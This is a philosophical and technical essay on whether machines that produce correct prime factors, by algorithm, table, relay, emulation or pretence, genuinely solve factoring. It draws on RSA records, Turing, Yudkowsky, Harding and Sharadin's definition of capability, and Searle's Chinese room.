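# Whether a system that factors numbers only by simulation solves the problem: output matching and genuine capacity in AI evaluation

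## Factoring a semiprime, and the different ways to produce the factors

Factoring a whole number means finding the primes that multiply together to make it. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself, such as 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11. A semiprime is the product of two primes, such as 15 = 3 × 5 or 8051 = 83 × 97. Every whole number greater than 1 has exactly one set of prime factors, apart from their order. IBM Quantum's teaching page *Two examples* calls this the fundamental theorem of arithmetic. So 83 and 97 are the only correct prime factors of 8051.

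A machine can produce that answer in very different ways. It may have worked out 83 and 97, looked them up, passed the question to something else, or reproduced what a mathematician would do. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about which of these count as solving the problem. People who test AI systems face this question in practice, because they always see the answer but only sometimes see how the machine produced it.

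### Two methods for 8051

The simplest method is trial division, which means dividing 8051 by each prime in turn until one leaves no remainder. The search can stop at the square root, a little under 90, because two factors larger than that would have a product larger than 8051. The first 22 primes, from 2 to 79, all leave remainders. The 23rd prime, 83, goes in exactly 97 times.

Pierre de Fermat's seventeenth-century method factors 8051 in one step. It uses the identity x² − y² = (x − y)(x + y), so writing 8051 as a difference of two squares gives a pair of factors. The smallest square above 8051 is 90² = 8100, and 8100 − 8051 = 49 = 7². Hence 8051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97.

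Fermat's method is clearly better for 8051, but 8051 is a favourable case. O'Donoghue, Tomašev and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind paper *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search*, note that the method is fast when both factors lie close to the square root, as they do here. The semiprime 8049 is 3 × 2683. Trial division finds the 3 at the second attempt, while Fermat's method must try 1,254 squares, from 90² to 1343², before the difference between the square and 8049 is itself a square. The difficulty of a factoring test therefore depends a good deal on how the tester picked the numbers.

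### Finding the factors and checking them

Checking an answer takes one multiplication. If the checker already knows that 8051 is a semiprime, confirming that 83 × 97 = 8051 is enough to show that the answer is correct, because no other pair of whole numbers above 1 has that product. The same check works for numbers hundreds of digits long, which a computer multiplies in far less than a second.

Finding the factors is much harder. RSA-896, for example, is a semiprime of 270 decimal digits, or 896 binary digits (bits), and its two prime factors have 135 digits each. No computer could finish factoring it by trial division, which would have to test roughly 2 × 10¹³² primes before reaching the smaller factor, or by Fermat's method, which would need about 2 × 10¹³⁰ squares. Fermat's method does slightly better because the two factors, which begin with 636 and 647, are fairly close together.

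The fastest known method for large numbers on ordinary computers, the number field sieve, builds on Fermat's idea. Fermat needed one square that exceeds the number by exactly another square. It is enough, though, to find two different numbers whose squares leave the same remainder on division by the number, and a search can assemble such a pair out of pieces. Suppose nobody had noticed 90². Three other squares exceed 8051 by amounts that contain only small primes:

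- 91² − 8051 = 230 = 2 × 5 × 23
- 93² − 8051 = 598 = 2 × 13 × 23
- 106² − 8051 = 3185 = 5 × 7² × 13

None of the three amounts is a square. In their product, however, every prime occurs an even number of times, so the product is a square, namely 20930². It follows that 91 × 93 × 106 and 20930 have squares that leave the same remainder on division by 8051. Dividing the two numbers themselves by 8051 leaves 3417 and 4828, which differ by 1411, and the largest number that divides both 1411 and 8051 is 83. That last step is cheap even for enormous numbers, thanks to an algorithm of Euclid's. (With bad luck it gives back only 1 or the original number, and the search has to try another combination.)

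Strictly, this is the principle of an older method, the quadratic sieve. The number field sieve collects its pieces with more elaborate polynomials, in number systems that extend the ordinary fractions. For a large number n its running time, as O'Donoghue and colleagues give it, is about

$$\exp\left(1.923\,(\ln n)^{1/3}(\ln \ln n)^{2/3}\right)$$

up to a correction in the exponent that matters less as n grows. In words, the work rises far more slowly than for trial division, where two extra digits mean roughly ten times as many divisions, but it still outgrows any fixed power of the number of digits.

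Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* program, which uses a version of the quadratic sieve, factors a 100-digit semiprime in under two minutes on a consumer graphics card. In 2020, a team used the number field sieve to factor a 250-digit semiprime, which took thousands of core-years, according to IBM Quantum. A core-year is one processor core working for a year.

The current public record is RSA-896. In November 2026 O'Donoghue and colleagues named an 896-bit modulus as the largest publicly factored, citing the person who factored it. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, dates the result to 19 September 2026, credits the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and prints both primes, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software to graphics processors, and that the run took ten days and about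 30 years of processor time. Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) counts 16 days between the announcement of factors for RSA-260 and this result. The number in an RSA name sometimes counts decimal digits and sometimes bits, as Cook explains in *New RSA number factored*, and RSA-260 has 862 bits. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* attributes the 2026 records to better engineering, not new mathematics.

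### What RSA encryption does with the gap

RSA encryption, named after Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, relies on factors being harder to find than to check. In a toy version, the owner of a key publishes 8051 and the exponent 5. To send the secret number 10, a sender computes 10⁵ = 100,000, divides by 8051 and sends the remainder, 3388. The owner raises 3388 to the power 3149, divides by 8051 and gets the remainder 10.

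The secret exponent 3149 undoes the public exponent 5 because 5 × 3149 is one more than a multiple of 82 × 96, where 82 and 96 are each one less than the primes 83 and 97. Anyone who has the primes can compute the secret exponent at once. Nobody has published a practical way to compute it without the primes when the number to be factored is large.

RSA keys are insecure if the number to be factored is too small. McPherrin (2026), in *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, searched old web browsers for weak keys and found a 512-bit one that Netscape had shipped in 1999. A desktop computer was enough to factor it, and with the two primes McPherrin could rebuild the private key. Keys in use today have at least 2048 bits. *Is RSA broken?* extrapolates from the running time of the number field sieve that a 2048-bit key is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896.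 Keys of 1024 bits are more vulnerable, and Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports two new ways to cut the cost of attacking them.

Nobody has proved that the gap must exist. A large enough quantum computer would close it, and IBM Quantum notes that the only evidence against a fast method for ordinary computers is that generations of mathematicians have failed to find one. In November 2026 rumours spread that an AI company had found one. *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (BigGo Finance, 2026) names a set of Google papers as a likely origin. Those papers prove how long the number field sieve takes but don't make it faster. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early December a British official confirmed a new discovery affecting encryption algorithms now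 in use, but declined to identify the algorithms. The public record is 896 bits, and someone may have gone further in private.

### Seven systems that might answer "83 and 97"

Suppose a tester types in 8051 and a system returns a pair of numbers. Any of the following could be on the other end.

1. A program running a factoring algorithm, such as trial division or the number field sieve.
2. A stored table, which pairs questions with answers and works nothing out. There are 25 primes below 100, so a table of 325 lines covers every product of two of them, 8051 included.
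3. A system tipped off by the way the tester chose the number. If every number on the test is a multiple of 83, one division does it.
4. A relay, which passes the question to another solver and hands back the reply.
5. An emulation of a person or machine that factors. A program might model a clerk doing trial division on paper, line by line, and read the answer off the modelled page.
6. A network that has learned to guess factors from examples, like the one that O'Donoghue and colleagues trained on semiprimes of up to 68 bits.
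7. A pretence, such as a story whose mathematician glances at 8051 and announces "71 and 113". The digits are the writer's invention, and one multiplication exposes them: 71 × 113 is 8023.

Whoever compiles the table can easily make entries by choosing two primes and multiplying them, so a table of huge semiprimes with correct factors could exist without anybody having factored anything. But there are more than 10²⁶³ products of two 448-bit primes, the size of the factors of RSA-896, and no table will hold more than a tiny fraction of them. Testers therefore prefer a fresh instance, meaning a problem that they generate at random and whose answer the system could not have had beforehand.

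A hint can give away more or less of the answer. Blake (2026) describes an algorithm for semiprimes in which one prime lies close to a number of the form c(a/b)ⁿ, with a, b, c and n whole numbers. Given the right a and b, it isolates a factor in time proportional to roughly the cube of the number of digits, which is very fast. Without them it has to search, and Blake's analysis shows that it does not threaten the semiprimes RSA uses, whose two primes are random and of equal length. Someone who runs the algorithm with the right a and b is running a factoring algorithm, but has also received a hint that removes most of the computation.

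The seven ways can also be combined. For instance, a relay may pass the question to a table. The RSA-896 record is hard to classify as just one of them, because Weis set the task, Claude adapted the software, and the software did the sieving. It is natural to say either "Claude factored RSA-896" or "the number field sieve factored it, with Claude's help".

### What "only by simulation" can mean

Someone who says that a machine factors numbers "only by simulation" could have any of three things in mind.

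One is emulation, in which the machine reproduces another system's steps closely enough to get the results that system actually gets. The modelled clerk divides 8051 by 2, then 3, then 5, and reaches the factor 83 on the 23rd prime, as a human clerk would. An emulation also reproduces the original's limits. If the clerk is careless with remainders, a faithful model will make the same mistakes.

The speaker may instead use "simulation" to mean pretence. An actor playing a mathematician can frown at a blackboard and write two numbers on it without doing any arithmetic. The numbers may be the right factors if the scriptwriter looked them up, but then they came from the scriptwriter's source, and the acting played no part in finding them.

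The weakest meaning is output matching, which means only that the machine gives the same answers as a competent solver, however it reaches them. A program running trial division does this, and so does a stored table, as long as it lists every number asked about.

Much of the dispute depends on which of these meanings of "simulation" people have in mind. Two people can agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it found the factors, because one takes "simulation" to mean emulation and thinks it obviously did, while the other takes it to mean pretence and finds that claim strange. Agreeing on what the word means would resolve this disagreement, but probably not every other one, since some philosophers deny that even a program running ordinary trial division is doing arithmetic.

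The size of the number also matters. A system that only pretends to factor could guess the factors of 8051 by luck. For a newly generated 270-digit semiprime, made-up factors have no realistic chance of multiplying to the right number, so if the answers keep being correct, either the system or something supplying its answers found the factors. Calling this a pretence is then a claim about where the factors were found.

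### Competence and performance

Linguists have long distinguished competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, the behaviour that may or may not show that capacity on a given occasion. A student who cannot factor at all but copies "83 and 97" from the next desk in an arithmetic exam gets full marks without the competence. Another student, who has factored dozens of such numbers at home, has the competence but panics and leaves the page blank.

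An examiner who sees only the two papers would rank the students in the wrong order. Separate desks and fresh questions will catch the cheat but won't help the anxious student, who needs a calmer room or a second try. With machines, it is often unclear which remedy fits. Stored tables and relays resemble the cheating student fairly closely. But when a learned network fails on longer numbers, a low score alone is not enough to tell whether it lacks the capacity or has a capacity that the test did not bring out.

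Capacity, in the sense of a standing ability to succeed at a task, also means little without limits on size and time. A correct trial-division program would factor RSA-896 if it could run for long enough, but that would take 10¹³² divisions, so it never will. One could say that the program has the competence and lacks only the time, or that it has no ability to factor that number at all. The second description is the useful one for anyone worried about an encryption key.

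### Four views

On one view, any system that reliably returns the right factors solves the problem, however it does so. Some philosophers object that a machine only appears to calculate, because its symbols stand for numbers only to the people who build and use it. Others hold that simulating a computation is carrying it out, so an emulated clerk who reaches 83 and 97 has factored 8051 as surely as a living one. A fourth view is that the answer depends on the method, so the same two primes can be evidence of a genuine capacity when one process produces them but not when another does.

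## The view that producing correct factors reliably is solving the problem

Early on 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260". Lu gave no method, apart from a remark about "good old paper and pencil" that may have been a joke. The claim could be checked without one. According to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, dividing RSA-260 by Lu's number on a calculator was enough. The division leaves no remainder, and the quotient is the other prime, which also has 130 digits. By the next day Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, had entered Lu's prime in an online database as the larger factor of RSA-260 and credited Lu with a new record, although Lu had still published no method.

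Someone who thinks correct output is enough can argue from this case that Lu factored the number, since the factors were right. On this view, how Lu did it is a separate question that can be answered later.

The early guesses about the method were poor. Scientific American supposed that Lu had tried randomly chosen primes until one divided RSA-260 exactly, and quoted another Cognition engineer's suggestion that this had taken at least seven months. It can't have happened that way. Near 10¹³⁰ about one whole number in 299 is prime, so there are about 3 × 10¹²⁷ primes with 130 digits, and only two of them divide RSA-260. A billion computers each testing a trillion primes a second for seven months would have tried fewer than 2 × 10²⁸ primes, with about a one in 10⁹⁹ chance of hitting either factor.

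*Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a Slovak news item by kjfriedo, summarises the technical description that Lu published on 9 September. The method was the number field sieve, and Lu heavily adapted the open-source program CADO-NFS to run it on graphics processors. The sieving produced 13.85 billion relations, which play the same role as 91² − 8051 = 2 × 5 × 23 in the small example. Removing duplicates left 8.3 billion. Finding a combination in which every prime occurs an even number of times then meant solving a system of equations with about 656 million rows. The whole computation used about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000, and the main run took about two weeks. Cognition's AI coding agents, called Devin, helped to write and tune the code, although the first press report had said that Lu seemingly used no AI.

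None of these corrections changed the verdict on the factors, but they show how little we can infer from one answer about the process behind it. They also leave open whether Lu's post established a capacity to factor numbers of that size. Luck could not have produced the factors of RSA-260, so one correct answer there is far better evidence than ten correct answers on numbers like 8051. But someone who had stolen the two primes from the company that set the challenge could have posted the same 130 digits without being able to factor the next number on the list.

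### Turing's test of answers

The idea of judging a machine by its answers goes back at least to the British mathematician Alan Turing. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to be worth arguing about, so in 1950 he proposed asking instead how well a machine would do in an "imitation game". In this game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in other rooms and tries to work out which is which. The interrogator can't see or hear either of them, and so can judge only by their answers.

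Turing saw that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. Such a machine might unfairly lose the imitation game, but Turing thought the difference need not trouble anyone if it won. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the mistake Turing was trying to avoid as anthropocentric bias, Millière and Rathkopf's term for dismissing a capacity because a machine doesn't achieve it in a recognisably human way. The opposite mistake is to read human traits into a machine too readily.

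One of Turing's sample questions is to add 34957 to 70764. The respondent pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but he later explains that a machine playing the imitation game would make deliberate mistakes, because perfect arithmetic would give it away.

The imitation game tests whether a machine's output matches a human's, including the mistakes. A machine that factored a 130-digit number mid-conversation would lose at once. A factoring test keeps Turing's rule that only the answers count, but checks them by multiplication instead of relying on an interrogator. This makes it much stricter in one respect, since clever conversation may fool an interrogator but can't change the product of two numbers.

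### Calculators that only simulate addition

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky mocked the phrase "only simulating" in his 2007 parable *Artificial Addition*. In the parable, people add by instinct without knowing how they do it. Their pocket calculators hold a giant table of sums for numbers from zero to one hundred, which experts typed in by hand. A calculator asked for two hundred plus two hundred returns "Error: Outrange". Many philosophers in this world argue that the calculators are "only simulating addition, rather than really adding".

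Everyone has a plan for doing better, but none of them asks what addition is. Some want to store more facts or build a calculator that reads arithmetic from the Web. Others would evolve a calculator, scan a human brain, or wait for computers as powerful as brains. One sceptic concludes from Gödel's theorem that the brain must use quantum physics to add. Another, in a joke about the philosopher John Searle, imagines translating all the rules into Chinese and finds no actual numbers in the system, "just labels that humans use for numbers".

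Yudkowsky drew two morals from the parable. One was a warning against believing statements that you could not work out again for yourself, and the other was a warning against talking around a gap in your understanding when you could fill it. Neither moral is that a machine with the right outputs really adds. On the first point, Yudkowsky sides with the philosophers to some extent. The calculators, like tape recorders, play back "twenty-one plus sixteen equals thirty-seven" because a person put it there, and they could not have produced it themselves.

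The parable undermines the philosophers' argument that the bad calculators fail because no machine can know what numbers mean. The philosophers notice a real defect, which is that the table stops at one hundred. But their explanation would apply equally to an ordinary calculator with an adding circuit, which can add two hundred and two hundred, so it can't explain why only the bad calculators fail. They lack a procedure for adding, and this shows in their answers once someone enters a large enough number.

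This argument persuades only readers who already believe that ordinary calculators add. Someone who denies that will say that both machines are simulating and that one has a wider range. The parable gives no reason to reject that view, and I doubt that any parable could.

### Predicting a list of semiprimes

In 2023 Yudkowsky used factoring in an argument about language models. These systems learn by predicting the next piece of text, and some people inferred that a model trained on human writing could never become more able than the humans who wrote it. Yudkowsky asked them to imagine a list on the internet in which every line gives the product of two primes, then the first prime, then the second. Whoever wrote the line "8051, 83, 97" chose two primes and did one multiplication. The model sees 8051 first, and to predict "83" it has to factor. Predicting a text can therefore take more ability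 than writing it did. (The order matters. If the line began with 83 and 97, the model would only have to multiply.)

The usual training score measures how much a model loses by not factoring. It penalises the model by log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that came next. If the primes are all below 100, a model that can't factor and treats the 25 candidates as equally likely loses log₂ 25, or about 4.6 bits, on the first prime in each line. With 448-bit primes, the size of the factors of RSA-896, it loses about 439 bits. A model that can factor loses at most one bit, because it may not know which prime comes first. Neither model loses anything on the second prime if it can divide.

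Yudkowsky did not expect the models of the time to succeed with large primes. He meant the example to show that a predictor is not necessarily limited to the abilities of the people it predicts. He also described an actress who plays a particular person and correctly guesses which mistakes that person would make. She need not be as error-prone as that person, and the same is true of Turing's machine, which gives wrong sums deliberately.

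The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit accepted that human ability does not limit how good a predictor can become, but argued that you can infer very little about what a trained system will do from what its training objective would reward. People would gain a lot from predicting lottery numbers, and some try, but nobody learns to do it. Every real predictor has limited resources and must use them where they reduce its errors most. This objection applies well to the semiprime list, because even 439 bits a line is a tiny loss when the training text runs to trillions of words, and a network would usually reduce its loss more by learning something easier.

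Kulveit also rejected Yudkowsky's claim that the models' task is harder than being a human. He argued that brains predict too, and that predicting everything that reaches the senses is as open-ended as predicting the internet. Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed only that being an actual human is not enough to predict all the text on the internet, and that he was not comparing the models' task with every task one could ascribe to a brain. He thought this narrower claim was enough to answer people who believed imitation could never surpass its source. Kulveit still thought that models and humans should be compared by how each is built and what limits each has.

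Kulveit seems right about what training produces. Yudkowsky also seems right about what success would mean, since a model that kept completing new lines correctly would need some way of getting the factors. We would have to test any particular model to find out whether it can do this.

### Lucky guesses

A single correct answer may be luck. A system that picks at random from the 25 primes below 100 has a 2 in 25 chance of naming a factor of 8051. The obvious fix is to require a minimum success rate, but researchers set that rate in different ways.

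*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) separates accuracy, the chance of a correct answer on one attempt, from capability, which asks whether a correct answer is among those the model can produce at all. In practice a question counts if the model's chance p of answering it exceeds a small threshold, typically between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

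$$1-(1-p)^k$$

so a model that is right one time in a hundred will succeed at least once in 500 attempts with a probability of over 99%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) is stricter, and requires a success rate far enough above zero to exclude "lucky guesses". It also shows how little a run of failures can prove. If a model fails 128 times out of 128, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/128, or 2.3%.

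A program that runs an unreliable model in a loop and checks every attempt is a reliable factoring program, because multiplying the proposed factors shows at once whether they are right. Most tasks have no such quick check, so one right answer among 500 is of little use until somebody finds it.

This view has the odd consequence that guessing at random can count as solving the problem for small numbers. Someone who guesses primes below 100 at random and checks each guess will find a factor of 8051 within 50 guesses about 98% of the time. This is a slow version of trial division, and it would be strange to deny that it factors 8051. The same procedure has practically no chance of factoring RSA-260. A success rate is therefore meaningful only when reported with the size of the numbers and the number of attempts allowed.

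### Success when the system tries

Reliability doesn't rule out every kind of accident. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) proposes that a model has a capability when it "would reliably succeed" at the task if it "tried". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) repeats this definition in its guidance on testing AI systems.

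Under the full definition, a model has a capability if there is some set of background conditions under which its output is reliably correct, across many instances of the task, when the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt and how the software picks each next word from the model's probabilities. One favourable set is enough, so a model that fails with a clumsy prompt but succeeds with a better one has the capability. The definition therefore allows for a gap between competence and performance.

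To show why reliability matters, Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each piece of text at random. It has some chance of printing the factors of RSA-896, but nobody would conclude that it can factor numbers.

Their other condition, non-coincidence, excludes systems that succeed by doing something other than the task. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model would answer correctly every time, but by following an instruction rather than adding the numbers. Harding and Sharadin cite a similar case from real tests, in which the language model BERT judged whether one sentence followed from others. It scored well largely by using shallow rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and did worse when researchers wrote examples on which those rules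 gave wrong answers.

Harding and Sharadin offer a two-part behavioural test for whether a model is "trying" to do a task, in a sense that involves no will or effort. The output should change when the tester changes something relevant to the task, and stay the same when the tester changes something irrelevant. For factoring, replacing 8051 with 8633, which is 89 × 97, should change the answer, but replacing "Factor 8051" with "Which two primes multiply to 8051?" should not. A model that always answers "83 and 97" fails the first part. A model that answers 79 and 101 however the tester phrases the question about 8051, and gives a different wrong pair for 8633, passes both parts, so it counts as trying to factor but getting it wrong.

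An evaluator who follows Harding and Sharadin's protocol collects answers under several sets of conditions, discards those that were not attempts, and measures the success rate among the rest. This helps with models that refuse. For example, a company might train its model to decline requests to factor other people's keys. Harding and Sharadin argue that such training mostly makes a model try less often, without changing how often it succeeds when it tries, so a refusal is poor evidence that the model can't factor the key.

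There are several objections, and Harding and Sharadin raise most of them themselves. Suppose the training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to try. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest also requiring that some action practically available to the model would lead to success, an amendment borrowed from work on human abilities.

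Throwing out non-attempts also gives an evaluator a way to excuse failures. If a model gets 90 semiprimes wrong and 10 right, someone who wants a good result can claim it tried only 10 times. To guard against this, Harding and Sharadin have the evaluator decide in advance what counts as trying, and they advise caution when few attempts are left after the exclusions. Both precautions are sensible, but they depend on the evaluator's honesty.

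A deeper difficulty is that behaviour may not settle which explanation of an output is best. Harding and Sharadin accept this and allow that an evaluator may have to look inside the model. They also concede that no behavioural test can separate two capacities that would produce the same behaviour in all conditions. Anyone who thinks real and apparent calculation are two such capacities will find that the test does not address the dispute at all.

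Looking inside the system would also make this a different kind of view. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes two ways of defining a capability. On the behavioural definition, a model can add over a certain range of inputs if its outputs there approximate the sums. On the internal definition, a model can add if it contains a circuit that can perform addition, even if that circuit is never active. A model with an idle adding circuit therefore has the capability on the internal definition but may lack it on the behavioural one, while a table of sums may meet only the behavioural definition. Harding and Sharadin start from behaviour, but their non-coincidence condition concerns why the outputs are correct, so it requires more than counting right answers.

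### The seven systems under this definition

| System | Answers to fresh semiprimes | Can it factor? |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring program | Correct, up to the size it can finish | Yes, up to that size |
| Stored table | Correct if the number is listed | Only where every number that comes up is listed |
| Tipped-off system | Correct for multiples of 83 | Only where every number is a multiple of 83 |
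| Relay | As good as its helper's | Yes, if the helper counts as part of the system |
| Emulated clerk | Correct as often as the clerk's would be | Yes, within the clerk's limits |
| Learned network | Correct at some measurable rate | Depends on the rate for numbers of that size |
| Pretence | Wrong, apart from lucky guesses | No |

The emulated clerk easily meets the definition, which doesn't depend on whether a system is simulating. An emulation that reliably finds factors can therefore factor, just as the program can.

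Harding and Sharadin's distinction between a general ability and one that exists only in a particular setting applies to the table and the tipped-off system. Their example is Kevin, who seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries but has only memorised which of the vases he has seen are which. An auction house that handles only those vases could happily employ him. They add that if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase there is, it would be fair to say that he could detect forgeries. By the same reasoning, the table of 325 lines can factor any product of two primes below 100. Many people will be reluctant to accept this, though no such table could exist for semiprimes of the size RSA uses, so the question doesn't arise there.

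The pretence fails because its answers don't count as attempts to factor, which is a less obvious reason than their being wrong. Suppose a language model writes the story about the mathematician, and the factors it invents change when the user changes the mathematician's name. The name is irrelevant to factoring, so the model was not trying to factor, and the evaluator throws its answers out. With no attempts left to judge, the evaluator has no evidence of the capability. If the factors instead depended only on the number, and were right for one fresh semiprime after another, the model would pass, even though it was writing fiction.

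### Why the method doesn't matter to the owner of a key

In computer security, the case for judging a factoring system by its output is practical. An attacker who has the two prime factors of a key can read the key owner's messages, whether the attacker calculated the factors, stole them or guessed them.

Some of the cheapest attacks exploit mistakes in making the key. In a talk titled *Factoring 1024-bit RSA*, Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues (2012) announced that they had factored a 1024-bit RSA number in an hour and a half, for $5 of rented computing. The number field sieve could not have factored a well-made key of that size with so little time and money. One known weakness is a prime that two keys share. If one owner publishes 8051 and another publishes 8383, which is 83 × 101, Euclid's algorithm finds the common factor 83 almost instantly. This breaks both keys, even though an examiner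 in mathematics might object that it is not a general method of factoring.

Security concerns also change how much reliability a tester should require. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful capabilities a single success may be cause for concern. A system that factors only one 2048-bit key in a thousand would be too unreliable for ordinary use but still a serious threat, especially because an attacker can check every answer before using it.

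The method matters for predicting which keys will be broken next. A faster algorithm would endanger every key, whereas stolen primes endanger only one. Lu's result lies between these cases, since Lu estimated, as kjfriedo reports, that the new software cut the resources needed for sieving in practice about tenfold compared with the best publicly known work, with no new mathematics. Cook puts the security of an 862-bit key like RSA-260 at 74 bits, meaning that breaking it takes about as much work as trying 2⁷⁴, or 2 × 10²², possible keys for an ordinary cipher. Such estimates depend on knowing the best available method and the resources it needs. Nadia Heninger, who helped set an earlier factoring record, told SciTechDaily that regular records are necessary for updating recommended key sizes. If a record's method stayed secret, people would know that keys of that size are unsafe, but they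 could not reliably estimate how safe larger keys are.

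## The view that a machine only appears to calculate

Some philosophers think that a machine could return the right factors of every semiprime it was given and still not calculate anything. They have at least three arguments for this. One concerns whether the machine understands its symbols, another what makes something a symbol, and a third what makes an answer correct. These arguments are easy to confuse, but they lead to different conclusions about a person who factors numbers by rote.

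### A room for factoring 8051

The best known of these arguments is the Chinese room. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he could not read, and a rule book in English. He followed the rules to choose which characters to hand out in response to those that came in, going only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside called the incoming characters questions and the outgoing ones answers, and they could not tell his answers from a native speaker's.

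Searle was attacking the claim, made by some AI researchers, that programs like Roger Schank's at Yale literally understood the short stories they answered questions about. If a story said that a man's hamburger arrived burned and that he stormed out without paying, such a program could answer that he had not eaten the hamburger.

The room resembles an older idea of Turing's. In 1948 he described a chess program for a "paper machine", meaning a person who follows written instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that this person need not know how to play chess, or even that the instructions are about chess.

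Searle's Chinese room is easy to adapt to factoring. Suppose the person in the room has never seen binary numerals, and a card comes through the slot with 13 marks, each either a squiggle or a squoggle, in Searle's terms. The people outside read a squiggle as 1 and a squoggle as 0, so they read the card as 1111101110011, or 8051 in binary. The rule book lists shorter strings of marks, which are the primes in the same notation. The person writes each string in turn under the marks from the card and follows rules such as "under two squiggles, write a squoggle". Following these rules amounts to doing long division, but none of them refers to numbers. At the 23rd string only squoggles remain, and the person follows an instruction to copy two strings onto a new card and push it out. The people outside read 1010011 and 1100001, or 83 and 97.

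Following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's outline of the original, the argument goes:

1. If running the right program were enough for understanding, anyone who ran this one would understand that 83 and 97 are the factors of 8051.
2. The person in the room runs it and understands nothing of the kind.
3. So running the program is not enough.

A computer running the same program has nothing that the person lacks, so Searle concluded that it doesn't understand either. His claim was only that a program alone isn't enough for understanding. He accepted that a machine could understand, because he thought that brains are machines and that something built with the same causal powers as a brain would understand as we do.

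### The systems reply

The most common objection to Searle is that the whole system understands, even though the person does not. The person is only one part of that system, which also includes the rule book, the list of strings and the scratch paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the many philosophers who have made this objection include Ned Block, Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor. Georges Rey compares the person to a computer's central processor, which nobody expects to understand anything by itself.

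Searle answered that the person could memorise the whole system. In the factoring version, the person memorises the rules and the list of strings, leaves the room and does all the work mentally. If someone in the street shows the person the 13 marks, the person thinks for a long time and writes down the two shorter strings, still without knowing that they stand for numbers. Searle argued that "there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him", so nothing outside the person could be doing the understanding.

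Defenders can say that the person now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands the marks. Searle thought this assumed what it had to prove, because the only reason to credit the second subsystem with understanding is that it has the right inputs and outputs with a program in between, and the dispute was about whether these are enough. He added that his stomach also takes something in, processes it and puts something out, so the same reasoning might oblige us to say that stomachs understand.

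The philosopher Jack Copeland has objected to the inference that if a person can't do something, no part of the person can. Part of someone's brain might solve certain equations to guide a throw, even though the person would sincerely deny being able to solve them. The objection seems stronger for solving than for understanding. It is plausible that something in the memoriser's head found the factors, since the memoriser has just written them down, but it is hard to believe that somebody in there knows what 83 is.

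### Storms, and what Searle conceded

Searle thought people believe machines can understand because they confuse simulating a process with duplicating it. Nobody expects that "a computer simulation of a rainstorm will leave us all drenched", or that a simulated fire will burn down the neighbourhood. He asked why anyone should expect a simulation of understanding to understand.

The comparison works for understanding if, as Searle supposed, understanding depends on the brain's chemistry the way milk depends on the chemistry of lactation. It is less convincing for factoring. A storm program outputs only a description of rain, but the room outputs the factors themselves, 83 and 97, which anyone could use to break the toy RSA key from the first section.

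Searle wrote that his desk adding machine "has calculating capacities, but no intentionality", where intentionality means the way thoughts are about things. In the same paper, he wrote that a computer that answers "4" when someone types in two plus two has no idea that "4" means 4, and that it does not process information in the sense in which people do when they think about arithmetic. The two remarks are compatible if calculating does not require knowing what the numerals mean. The Chinese room is therefore an argument that the machine doesn't understand the problem, and it gives no reason to think that the problem remains unsolved.

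Searle's argument doesn't favour people over machines either, since a person is the one who fails to understand in his thought experiment. It counts against anyone who, like the person in the room, factors by rote without knowing that the marks are numerals. Most rote learners do know this. A pupil who has memorised the steps of long division without seeing why they work still knows that 8051 is a number and that 83 goes into it, so the argument doesn't apply to that pupil.

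### Who reads the zeros and ones?

In his Chinese room argument, Searle assumed that a computer manipulates symbols and denied only that the symbols mean anything to it. Ten years later he decided that this granted computers too much. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, an address to the American Philosophical Association, Searle (1990) argued that a machine's states are symbols only in relation to people who treat them as symbols.

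Searle starts from the textbook account of computation as the manipulation of symbols such as 0 and 1. Physically, a computer contains voltages, and engineers have decided that one level counts as 0 and another as 1. They could have used water pipes or, in Block's example, cats, mice and cheese. Being a 0 is therefore not a physical property like mass. Someone has to assign it, so whether a thing is computing also depends on someone's assignment. Searle calls this "observer-relative".

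Searle illustrated the point with a machine that multiplies six by eight. An engineer might explain that the machine adds six to itself seven times. It does the adding by converting the numbers to binary, and it handles the binary numbers by printing and erasing zeros and ones. Many of Searle's opponents admitted that nothing in the circuit corresponds directly to multiplication, but insisted that it really does manipulate zeros and ones. Searle replied that if people are only reading the multiplication into the circuit, they are only reading the zeros and ones into it too.

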